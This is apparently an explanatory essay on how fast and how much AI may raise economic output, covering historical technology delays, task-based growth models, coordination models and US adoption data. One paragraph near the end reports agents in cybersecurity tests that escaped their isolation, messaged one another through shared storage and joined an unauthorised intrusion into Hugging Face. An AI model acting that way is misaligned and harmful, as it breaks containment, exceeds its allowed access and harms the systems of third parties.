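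Merali's experiment comes closer to measuring what the work is worth to a buyer, because payments depended on whether the work was acceptable and on its quality grade. But the price per task was fixed, and a real firm may not need twice as many reports. A firm also has to pay for the AI, for review and for mistakes found later. None of these trials compared whole firms or teams with and without AI, so they don't show how much AI adds to a firm's profits.

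METR also asked how much salary people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29%. It considers this weak evidence because most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer. For a future survey, METR suggests asking employers how much they would have to be paid to give up the tools, and taking workers' access away for a month in some cases so that the answers have consequences.

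## How long ready technologies take to change an economy

The trials with workers lasted months at most, while a firm may need years to reorganise around a new tool. Earlier general-purpose technologies provide a longer record. Electricity greatly raised factory productivity, but only about four decades after the first power station opened.

### Why users have to invent too

The standard economic theory of this delay comes from *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992). In this theory, a general-purpose technology produces much of its benefit indirectly, by making its users' own research more productive. For example, an electric motor doesn't improve a factory much by itself, but it gives engineers a reason to design a better factory.

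Most of the gains therefore depend on inventions that users still have to make, and neither the users nor the technology's developer may have enough reason to go first. Suppose a company could develop a smaller motor for $10 million. It would earn $6 million from sales, and ten manufacturers would each gain $1 million by designing machines around the motor. The total gain would be $16 million, but the company would lose $4 million, so it doesn't develop the motor, and the manufacturers don't design machines for it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that both sides will innovate "too little, too late" if they deal with each other only through ordinary sales.

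### How factories took up electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. By 1900 only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a newsletter article on the work of the economic historian Paul David. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), David used this history to explain why measured productivity was not advancing quickly in his own time, even though microelectronics was.

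A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. When electricity arrived, owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts. Many later used "group drive", in which each motor turned a shorter shaft for a group of related machines. This saved some energy, but the machines still had to stand where the shafts could reach them.

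The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. As David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, factory walls no longer had to support heavy shafts, so firms could build lighter, single-storey buildings. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, which stopped materials from travelling back and forth. They could also alter one department without shutting down the whole plant.

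Owners were slow to make this change because replacing a factory that still worked seldom paid. This alone can delay a technology for decades. If firms replace 3% of their remaining old factories each year, and only new factories use electricity well, about half of all factories will still be old after 22 years. Power also had to become cheap, and its real price fell substantially only after about 1914–17, when large regional power stations overtook factories' own generators.

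Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) in US manufacturing had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, or 76% over the decade. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

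David and Wright attribute the productivity surge across industries to electricity and rising wages together. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before, which gave firms a new reason to use labour well. Output per unit of capital also rose more in industries that electrified more, so electricity clearly contributed. But nobody can say when the surge would have come if labour had stayed cheap.

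### Steam and computers

James Watt's first commercial steam engines started work in 1776, but steam railways spread only from the 1830s. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, date the information technology era from 1971. US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that productivity growth tended to be lower during electrification (1894–1930) and the information technology era than at other times, even though the electrification era includes the 1920s boom.

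These few cases are the main historical evidence for a long delay, and economists chose them knowing how they turned out. Longer lists include lasers and the factory system, but David and Wright doubt that there have been so many separate revolutions. The choice of cases also matters for the 2020 claim because a technology that looked broad and mature but changed little is unlikely to be on any list. The lists therefore can't show how often this happens.

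### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay comes from the way statisticians measure output. National accounts count a firm's purchase of a machine as investment, which is part of output, but when the firm pays its own staff to redesign procedures or retrain colleagues, the accounts usually record the wages and no new asset. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show that this omission makes productivity growth look too low in a technology's early years and too high later.

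In a hypothetical firm, 100 workers each make one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them redesign production instead. The redesign has no effect until it is complete. In the third year, the ten return to production and the 100 workers make 120 units.

| Year | Recorded output | Unrecorded investment | Official productivity | Full productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
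| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 120 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

Official productivity is recorded output divided by the number of workers. Full productivity also counts the ten workers' redesign as output in years 1 and 2, valued at what they would otherwise have made. In year 3 it counts the finished redesign as an input, like a machine. If using this asset costs 4 units a year, total input is 104 and full productivity is 120/104, or about 1.15. Official productivity falls by 10% and then rises by a third, while full productivity stays level and then rises by 15%.

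Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the level of US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure once unrecorded investment connected with computer hardware and software is counted. In their 2018 working paper, they put the gap at 11.3% for the end of 2004. The increase suggests that firms were still building up these unrecorded assets faster than they were drawing on them.

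Better accounting wouldn't remove the whole dip, though. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* models an economy that really does grow slowly or shrink at first, because a new technology has little effect until firms have built enough of the other things it needs. Poor productivity figures are also no evidence that the J-curve's later boom is coming, because a firm that reorganises around a useless technology goes through the same early dip.

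### AI in American factories

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for a J-curve inside firms. They and the US Census Bureau surveyed manufacturers about their use of AI in tasks such as quality control, equipment maintenance and sales forecasting. About 23% of plants used some AI in 2021. Firms did not yet have today's language models, so most of this AI was software that makes predictions or recognises images.

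Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. A second method, designed to separate causation from correlation, estimated a loss of roughly 44%. McElheran and colleagues don't consider this loss typical, because it applies to plants whose adoption of AI depended on whether they had AI skills. The estimate is surprisingly large even for those plants, so its direction is more credible than its size.

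The losses seem to reflect real disruption as well as accounting. Plants with AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. A system that learns to run a production line may have to try many settings, and the bad ones waste output. Older plants did worst, and about half of their productivity loss was associated with abandoning management routines that had worked, such as regular reviews of production targets and problems.

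Later results were better. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Firms of all ages that used more AI also added jobs while manufacturing as a whole lost them. But these comparisons cover only businesses that survived, so they leave out any that failed partly because of AI. The data end in 2022 and don't show when each plant adopted AI. The evidence therefore supports a dip followed by growth, but can't show how many years the dip lasts.

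Young factories have fewer old routines to lose. If this holds for newer kinds of AI, change may come largely through new firms that organise around AI from the start. The speed of that change would then depend on how quickly these firms take customers from older ones.

### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to follow the pattern of electricity. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates four stages: new methods, products built on them, adoption by individuals and firms, and the wider changes in organisations, laws and habits that make the technology productive. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and they expect its economic effects to be transformative but to take decades, even if its methods improve arbitrarily fast.

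Products lag behind methods because developers can't always learn from failure quickly. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, and its losses harmed no one. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but this has taken more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. In offices, much of the information a system needs isn't written down, so it may have to learn how each organisation works separately.

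Safety concerns slow adoption. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor already suspected sepsis. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly. They are a weaker reason to expect delay in routine office work, where mistakes do less harm and somebody can often correct them.

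The final stage often requires many people to change together. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are plain. No airline or airport can replace such a system alone.

They also argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can make a new model available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they won't necessarily use it or rearrange their work around it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

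Narayanan and Kapoor later conceded, in their 2025 guide, that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They describe the core of their view as the claim that a chain of causes connects AI's abilities to its effects, and they call this claim so weak that many readers find it almost tautological. But it doesn't imply how many years the effects will take. The forecast of decades comes from the comparison with electricity and computers, so it is only as reliable as that comparison.

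They add in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. Narayanan made this condition more prominent in a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through self-improvement. Without such a break, Narayanan expects work to look fundamentally different in a couple of decades, and said that the final stage had not really begun even in software engineering.

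### Why AI might spread faster

Much of what delayed electricity doesn't apply to AI. Factories had to wait for power stations and cheap electricity, and then for their old buildings to wear out. An office that already has computers can start using a language model the same day, without replacing its building. If old buildings and expensive power caused much of the 40-year delay, the delay for AI could be much more than "slightly" shorter.

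AI can also do some of its own installation, because connecting a model to a firm's records is largely programming, one of the things current models do best. AI developers also work more closely with users than in the ordinary sales Bresnahan and Trajtenberg warned about. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. Both kinds of help shorten the technical part of adoption, but firms still have to settle disputes between departments and get regulators' approval.

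The most important difference is that AI might take over whole jobs. Firms are already organised around workers, with job descriptions, deadlines and managers who check results. An AI that could read the same messages and meet the same standards as a worker could fit into that structure, and the firm could put off redesigning it.

In the 2026 talk, Narayanan answers that factory owners also hoped for a drop-in replacement, and that it didn't work. This doesn't settle the question, because electric motors and AI affect very different shares of a firm's costs. If power makes up 5% of a factory's costs and a new motor saves a fifth of it, total costs fall by only 1%, so any large gain has to come from redesigning the factory. If wages make up 60% of an office's costs and AI does half the work at a tenth of the price, total costs fall by 27% without any reorganisation.

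These invented figures assume that AI can do half the work to the required standard, and Narayanan has better evidence on this point. In software, writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. People still take as long as before to decide what to build and to test, maintain and take responsibility for it. Narayanan's group also found that AI agents became only 5 to 10 percentage points more reliable over roughly two years, while their accuracy rose sharply. The group's measure of reliability included whether an agent gets the same result each time and whether it can detect its own failures.

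The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that AI can learn the remaining tasks too, including managing other AIs. Developers can pay people to record themselves doing a job and then train on the recordings. In theahura's view, the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually cover everything people can do. That is too simple for a question about timing, since a hospital may have to wait for approval however capable the system is, but the assumption about what AI will eventually cover still matters most. Electricity is a good guide if AI remains a tool that people operate, whereas a firm can gain a great deal before it reorganises if AI becomes a substitute for those people.

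The evidence still favours Narayanan's view for employees' work, since none of the models Epoch AI tested produced work that met Epoch's standard for staff. The reply is stronger for self-contained freelance projects, where the client has little to reorganise.

The possibility that AI might improve itself is a separate reason to doubt the comparison. As the journalist Derek Thompson puts it, cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main limits lie outside the software. A new medical treatment, for example, can need 10 to 15 years of clinical trials with thousands of people. Their answer is good for medicine and other fields that depend on slow experiments, but weaker for accounting or customer service, where a better system could be useful as soon as a firm trusts it.

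### How long "mid-term" would have to be

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues predicted massive change in the "short-term or mid-term" for technologies that are both broad and ready. These are the delays in the three historical cases:

| Technology | In commercial use | Large effects on the economy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1776, Watt's first commercial engines | From the 1830s | More than 50 years |
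| Electricity | 1882, Edison's first central station | 1919–29 | About 40 years |
| Computers | 1971, first commercial microprocessor | Mid-1990s | About 25 years |

Judging by this record, "mid-term" would have to cover at least 25 years, and 40 would be safer. Few governments or firms plan that far ahead. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues themselves say that even the Internet took 20 years to reach mass adoption.

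The apparent trend toward shorter delays in the table, which might suggest 10 or 15 years for AI, depends on the starting dates. Firms could buy computers from the early 1950s, and counting from then makes the delay for computers more than 40 years, about the same as for electricity.

The claim is more plausible if "ready" means more than it did in Martínez-Plumed and colleagues' 2020 ratings. In 1882 electricity was ready for lighting a few streets and offices. Factories did not have both unit drive and cheap power from large stations until around 1914–17, and the productivity surge followed within about a decade. Because the 2020 ratings left out the cost of deployment, electric factories would have counted as ready before most owners could profit from building one. If readiness includes an affordable price and a version that suits the main use, ten years is a defensible "mid-term", at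 least on the evidence of this one case. For AI, those ten years would begin when employers can buy a system that does most of a job to their standard for less than they pay a person.

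## Why capable AI may add little or much to output

Once firms use AI widely, total output depends on how much of the economy's work AI does and how much still has to wait for people. Economists' estimates and scenarios for the gain in output range from under 1% over ten years to 32% by 2030.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate is from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated in 2024. The paper uses a version of Hulten's theorem, under which making a task cheaper raises total factor productivity by the percentage saving multiplied by the task's share of the economy. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of the economy and software makes it 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.2%.

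Acemoglu needed four numbers. Tasks that AI can do or speed up make up 19.9% of the economy's work, weighted by pay. Using AI would pay off within ten years for 23% of those tasks. AI would save 27% of the labour cost of each one, and labour is 57% of the total cost. The gain over ten years is therefore:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

The total is 0.7%, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. The weakest inputs are the 23%, from research on machine vision, and the 27%, from early trials of chatbots.

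In this calculation, a broader technology affects a larger share of tasks, while a more mature and affordable one is profitable in more of them and saves more on each. But even if AI did all the labour in the exposed 19.9% of tasks at no cost, the gain would be only 0.199 × 0.57, or about 11%. Over ten years, that would roughly double normal US productivity growth, which is a big improvement. By this method, only AI that covers far more of the economy's work could cause an industrial revolution.

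### How newer inputs change the answer

Acemoglu's formula multiplies the four numbers, so doubling any of them doubles the result. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that around 42% of jobs are potentially exposed to AI. It counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, which isn't quite what Acemoglu measured. Using 42% in the formula anyway raises the ten-year gain to about 1.5%.

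Merali kept Acemoglu's 19.9% and 57% but replaced the cost saving with a productivity boost of 175%, extrapolated from the experiment with consultants, analysts and managers. Multiplying the three numbers gives a gain of about 20% over ten years, which seems much too high. A cost saving cannot exceed 100%, and people who are 175% more productive finish a task in 36% of the time, which saves 64% of the labour cost. Using 64% reduces the gain to about 7%. Merali also left out Acemoglu's 23%, in effect assuming that AI pays off in every exposed task. Including it reduces the gain further, to 1.7%.

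Anthropic made a similar calculation in January 2026. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic assumed that AI makes tasks 9 to 12 times as fast, whereas Acemoglu's inputs imply 1.2 to 1.6 times. Anthropic estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth, or 0.7 to 1.2 after adjusting for failures and bottlenecks. The large difference in speed only triples the time saved, from 29% when people work 1.4 times as fast to 90% when they work ten times as fast. Much of the remaining difference between the two results must come from how many tasks people use AI for.

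The most detailed recent version is by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's own research institute. Their middle scenario assumes that by 2030 AI affects 30% of the economy's tasks, that people use it 40% of the time they do those tasks, and that it cuts the cost by 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, or about 36%. With labour at 60% of the economy, the gain is:

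0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.03

Productivity is then about 3% higher than it would be without AI, but GDP is 8.3% higher. GDP rises more because automation makes machines more useful, so firms build more of them, and GDP includes what the extra machines produce. In the low scenario, GDP is 1.6% higher by 2030. In the high scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and GDP is 32% higher and growing by 15% a year.

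Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios, so the 32% isn't a forecast. They show that one standard method can produce either a barely visible change or a transformation, depending on how much work AI will do and how widely people will use it. Economic theory can't determine those numbers.

### What the calculation leaves out

Acemoglu's formula adds up savings on work that people already do, so it can't include the value of products that don't exist yet. In 1900, a similar calculation for electricity would have covered cheaper lighting and factory power but missed radio and air conditioning.

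Newer models don't really fix this. Korinek and colleagues allow AI to create new tasks for people, but these only make up for some of the work AI takes over. The new tasks shift income back towards workers and reduce the demand for machines, which makes the rise in GDP smaller, and they add no new kinds of product. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat inventions as better ways to do old tasks, as when the ox and plough replaced digging by hand and the tractor replaced the ox. They point out that if every task is essential, adding one can even lower output, because it can hold up production. Treating inventions this way makes their model simpler, but it also means nobody in this debate has a good estimate of what new products would add.

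AI could also speed up invention. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu excludes the most important channels and that wider use of deep learning in research could by itself double productivity growth. Korinek and colleagues include research but find that it adds little by 2030. In their model, research spending is a share of GDP, so if AI makes GDP 5% higher, research gets 5% more money and productivity grows by at most 1.05% a year instead of 1%. Even in their high scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030.

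This is a good reason not to expect much from faster invention within four years. It's a weaker reason to expect little over the longer term, because the gains accumulate and the model leaves out most of the feedback that would occur if AI improved AI research. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound.

Adding up savings task by task also ignores how tasks depend on one another. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) notes that two occupations with the same average exposure to AI may fare very differently if the tasks in one form a chain. For example, a lawyer who can draft a contract in a minute still has to wait for the client to decide on the terms.

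### Why a few slow tasks can hold back output

Suppose a train covers half of its route instantly and the other half at its usual speed. The journey takes half as long, so the average speed doubles, and no improvement on the fast half can raise it further. Average speed over equal distances is a harmonic mean, in which the slowest parts count most. If tasks combine in the same way, and AI makes a share *s* of them *a* times as productive, output is multiplied by:

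1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*a*)

Making half the tasks ten times as productive multiplies output by 1.8, and making them a hundred times as productive multiplies it by 1.98. Even infinite productivity in half the tasks only doubles output. If AI makes 90% of tasks infinitely productive, output is ten times as high. Most of that gain comes from the later tasks, because going from 80% to 90% adds as much output as going from 0% to 83%.

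How severe the bottlenecks are depends on how well an economy can make up for a shortage of one kind of work with more of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0 they can't make up for it at all, and at σ = 0.5 tasks combine as in the harmonic mean. Jones and Tonetti give the general formula for infinite productivity in some tasks:

gain = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

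Here *s* is the share of spending that goes to those tasks. The results differ enormously:

| Work that becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times current output | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all work | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% of all work | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. At that value, unlimited free cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. At 1 or above, no task is essential and the gain has no limit. Since nobody has observed an economy with unlimited cognitive work, all of these estimates come from much smaller changes.

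The formula also makes the gains look small by holding the output of the remaining tasks fixed, as if everyone whose work AI took over stopped working. If all those people and their equipment could move to the remaining tasks, and the people were as good at them as those already there, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ) instead. With σ = 0.5, automating half of all work would quadruple output rather than double it. With σ = 0.3, automating cognitive work would raise output by 78% rather than 19%.

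The truth is probably in between, since some accountants could retrain as electricians, but not all of them, and not in a year. Korinek and colleagues model this kind of career change. In their high scenario, wages for non-cognitive work end up 34% higher than they would have been without AI, because that work remains scarce.

### Growth with weak links

Economists applied this reasoning to AI well before current models existed. As Jones and Tonetti summarise it, a 2019 chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that bottlenecks may limit automation's effect on growth, but that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

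Charles Jones has since developed the first half of that result in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He calls the slow tasks "weak links" and gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains come late.

Jones and Tonetti simulate the US economy to estimate how soon AI could raise growth. In one version, AI continues the automation of the past 70 years. Growth rises from about 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other version, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and, if machines can eventually do everything, explodes around 2060.

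Within the slower version, they also compared a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which 3% of tasks always need people. In the long run, growth explodes in the first future and falls to about 0.5% a year in the second, but the two are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If this is right, we couldn't tell from decades of ordinary growth figures whether a transformation was coming.

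But I wouldn't trust the dates. To calibrate the model, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool what share of tasks firms had automated in each period, a measurement they call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines across private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms automated at half the rate ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The speed of the simulated growth depends on these estimates, though the general point about weak links doesn't.

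Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of the reasoning but expects AI to automate the weak links sooner and economic growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti think people may keep some tasks for decades, including rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Automating the electrical work depends mostly on progress in robotics, which could be quick. Automating the care work also depends on whether patients and their families want a person there, which better machines may not change.

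### If machines can do every essential task

As *s* approaches 100%, the formula's answer grows without limit, so it can't describe an economy with no weak links left. Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) covers this case by assuming that machines can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which is necessary for continued growth, from supplementary work, such as live theatre, which isn't, even if people value it.

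As computing power becomes more plentiful, firms automate all the bottleneck work and may leave some of the supplementary work to people. From then on, output grows roughly as fast as the economy can add computing power. Wages approach the cost of the computing that could do the same work. If $8 of computing can replace an hour of a translator's time, clients won't pay a translator much more than $8 for that hour. Labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero, even if wages don't, because computing power grows faster than the number of workers.

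Restrepo's result shows that the limits in the weak-link models come from tasks that machines can't do, and disappear once machines can do them. But it describes where the economy ends up, and gives no date for getting there. It also assumes that machines can do essential physical work, such as mining and construction, as well as the office work that current AI models are good at. An AI that could do every job on a computer would still be a long way from meeting that assumption.

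### Competence and coordination

All these models treat an economy as a collection of tasks, but firms also depend on people working together. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, argues that AI will transform the economy only when it fits into organisations or can form its own. The paper distinguishes competence, which is how good a worker or an AI is at particular tasks, from coordination, which is how well it works with others.

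In their example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the opposite scores. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its workers' average scores in the two skills. A coder or writer working alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 in each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI that scores 4 at both would beat every person in an individual test, but it would still lose to the team if it cost as much and coordinated equally well.

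The example also includes coordinators, who score 1 at both skills and would come last if tested individually, but are very good at helping others work together. Two of them raise the total output of twelve specialists from 165 to 182, and they earn nearly ten times what they could get outside the firm.

Coordination determines how large a firm should be. In a firm with *m* workers, competence *L* and average coordination *c*, the example gives:

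output per worker = *L* × *e*^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^(*c* − 1)

The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The last factor is the cost of keeping everyone informed and working towards the same goal. If *c* is below 1, this cost eventually outweighs the gain, and output per worker is highest when:

*m* = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1

Competence doesn't appear in this formula. Doubling it doubles output per worker at every size, so the best size stays the same. Coordination changes the best size dramatically:

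| Coordination | Best firm size | Output per worker at that size, if competence is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.95 | 34 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 |
| 1 | No limit | Approaches 5.8 |

When the value is above 1, a larger firm is always more productive than a smaller one. In a big enough market, a single AI firm would end up with almost all the sales. Imas and colleagues add that regulation, limited capacity and competition between AI providers would probably prevent this in practice.

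An industry's firms could therefore stay about the same size despite large gains in competence, while a small gain in coordination could reorganise the industry when coordination is already close to 1. That gain might be too small to show up in any benchmark.

An industry can reorganise without becoming much more productive, though. If coordination rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the best firm size goes from 174 to as large as the market allows. But even with a million AI copies, output per copy is only about 6.6, compared with 5.4 before. That lets the giant firm undercut its rivals, but buyers gain much less than the change in the industry suggests.

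A small improvement can also have a large effect at coordination levels other than 1. In another version of the example, people and AI copies cost the same and AI scores 4 at both skills. Human teams make 13.8 units per worker. An AI copy makes 13.4 units if its coordination is 0.84 and 14.1 if it is 0.86. Between those values, AI becomes cheaper per unit, human-only firms close, and the number of employed specialists falls from twelve to zero. Raising AI's competence by 5% instead would also increase its output from 13.4 to 14.1, so the sudden change comes when AI becomes cheaper than a human team, whichever ability improves.

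Competence can also replace workers gradually. Imas and colleagues model a firm that employs both people and AI. When they raise AI's scores from 3 to about 3.3 without changing coordination, the firm steadily reduces its specialists from 4.6 to none (the model allows fractions of a worker). Their claim that competence may change little therefore holds for firm size but not for jobs.

### How well AI agents work together

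Imas and colleagues collect evidence that current AI agents coordinate poorly. One 2025 study they cite found that teams of agents failed at 41 to 87% of tasks because they lost information when handing over work, misunderstood one another or didn't check results properly. In another, adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70% on planning tasks whose steps had to be done in order. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to agents working together rather than to single agents working for longer. His colleagues have found that agents trained as a team easily slip into working separately.

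The most useful figure for the model comes from Toby Ord's 2026 experiments, which Imas and colleagues interpret as showing a coordination value of 0.48 to 0.68. At those values, ten times as many agents would produce only three to five times as much, and the formula for firm size gives a best team of two to five copies.

Those numbers are far below 1, but they may understate the value of agent teams. Imas and colleagues point out that Ord's experiments don't count the time saved when many agents work at once, which is often the main reason to use them. The 2025 studies also tested older models. On APEX-Agents, the team version of Apodex 1.1 did slightly better than the single-agent version.

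An incident in July 2026 suggests that AI agents can coordinate on a large scale, though not always on what people want. During cybersecurity tests, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a shared storage area and used it as a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the testers would grade them, and 700 of the agents took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Imas and colleagues cite this as a failure of coordination because the agents weren't doing their assigned tasks, but it also shows hundreds of agents acting together without anyone organising them. A firm would need the same cooperation on work it had chosen.

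Imas and colleagues admit that their model's formula is "a little 'ad hoc'", and they chose the 1.75 in it for the example, so the firm sizes aren't predictions. They also assume that firms can rent any number of AI copies at the same price, but a firm that wanted millions of copies might drive up the price of computing.

The most questionable assumption is that competence and coordination can improve separately. If agents fail as a team partly because one agent's mistake misleads the others, more accurate agents will do better on individual tests and also work better together. A forecaster who treats competence and coordination as independent could then underestimate how soon an industry might reorganise.

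## What the economic data show so far

Surveys and national accounts show roughly how much work firms have given to AI so far, though economic models can't determine how much they will give it in the future. In the United States, many firms use AI a little and AI companies' revenue is growing fast, but any effect on national productivity or total employment is still hard to see.

### Adoption, intensity and revenue

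Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that had rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Big firms use AI more than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the latest six surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

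In November 2025, the Bureau broadened its question from AI use in producing goods or services to AI use in any part of the business. Under the old question, only about 13% of even the largest firms reported using AI by September 2025. The new wording could account for the sudden jump in adoption that appears when the two series are joined.

Most businesses are small, so the share of firms that use AI can understate the share of people who work at those firms. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* describes a Census study in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, and those firms employed 32% of workers.

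These figures don't measure how much anyone uses AI, because a firm counts as a user even if only one employee asked a chatbot one question that fortnight. Three other surveys also looked at how extensively AI is used. Alex Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and colleagues surveyed US workers, according to a February 2026 Economist article republished by Mint. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 business owners who had taken part in its small-business programme, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

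| Survey | How many use AI | How much they use it |
|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | 41% of workers (November 2025) | 5.7% of all working hours (mid-2025) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% of firms | 1.5 hours a week for the average executive |
| Goldman Sachs | 86% of small firms (August 2026) | 15% have fully integrated it into their core operations |

The adoption figures differ partly because the surveys reached different people. Owners who join a business programme are probably keener on new tools than most. But all three surveys found shallow use, and *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also describes adoption at US firms as "widespread but shallow". Bick's estimate of working hours was up from 4.1% in late 2024, but it is more than a year old and the figure has probably risen since.

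Revenue can grow a lot without many new users. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day. A customer who paid for that much would bring in $50,400 in a month of 21 working days, as much as 2,520 people who each pay $20 a month.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reports that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's gross output. It also finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which suggests that much of the AI companies' revenue from business customers comes from a minority of heavy users.

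Gross output measures what an industry sells, not what it adds to the economy. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI but serves the same clients at the same fees, the AI company's sales rise by $1 million. GDP stays the same because it leaves out what firms buy from one another to make their own products. It rises only if the law firm does more work or if workers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

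### Growth from building data centres

Much of the early argument about AI and growth concerned the construction of data centres, not the use of AI. In September 2025 the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in data centres and information technology accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of that year, and that without it GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). But economists at Goldman Sachs later concluded that AI investment had made "basically zero" difference to growth in 2025 (The Spokesman-Review, *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*).

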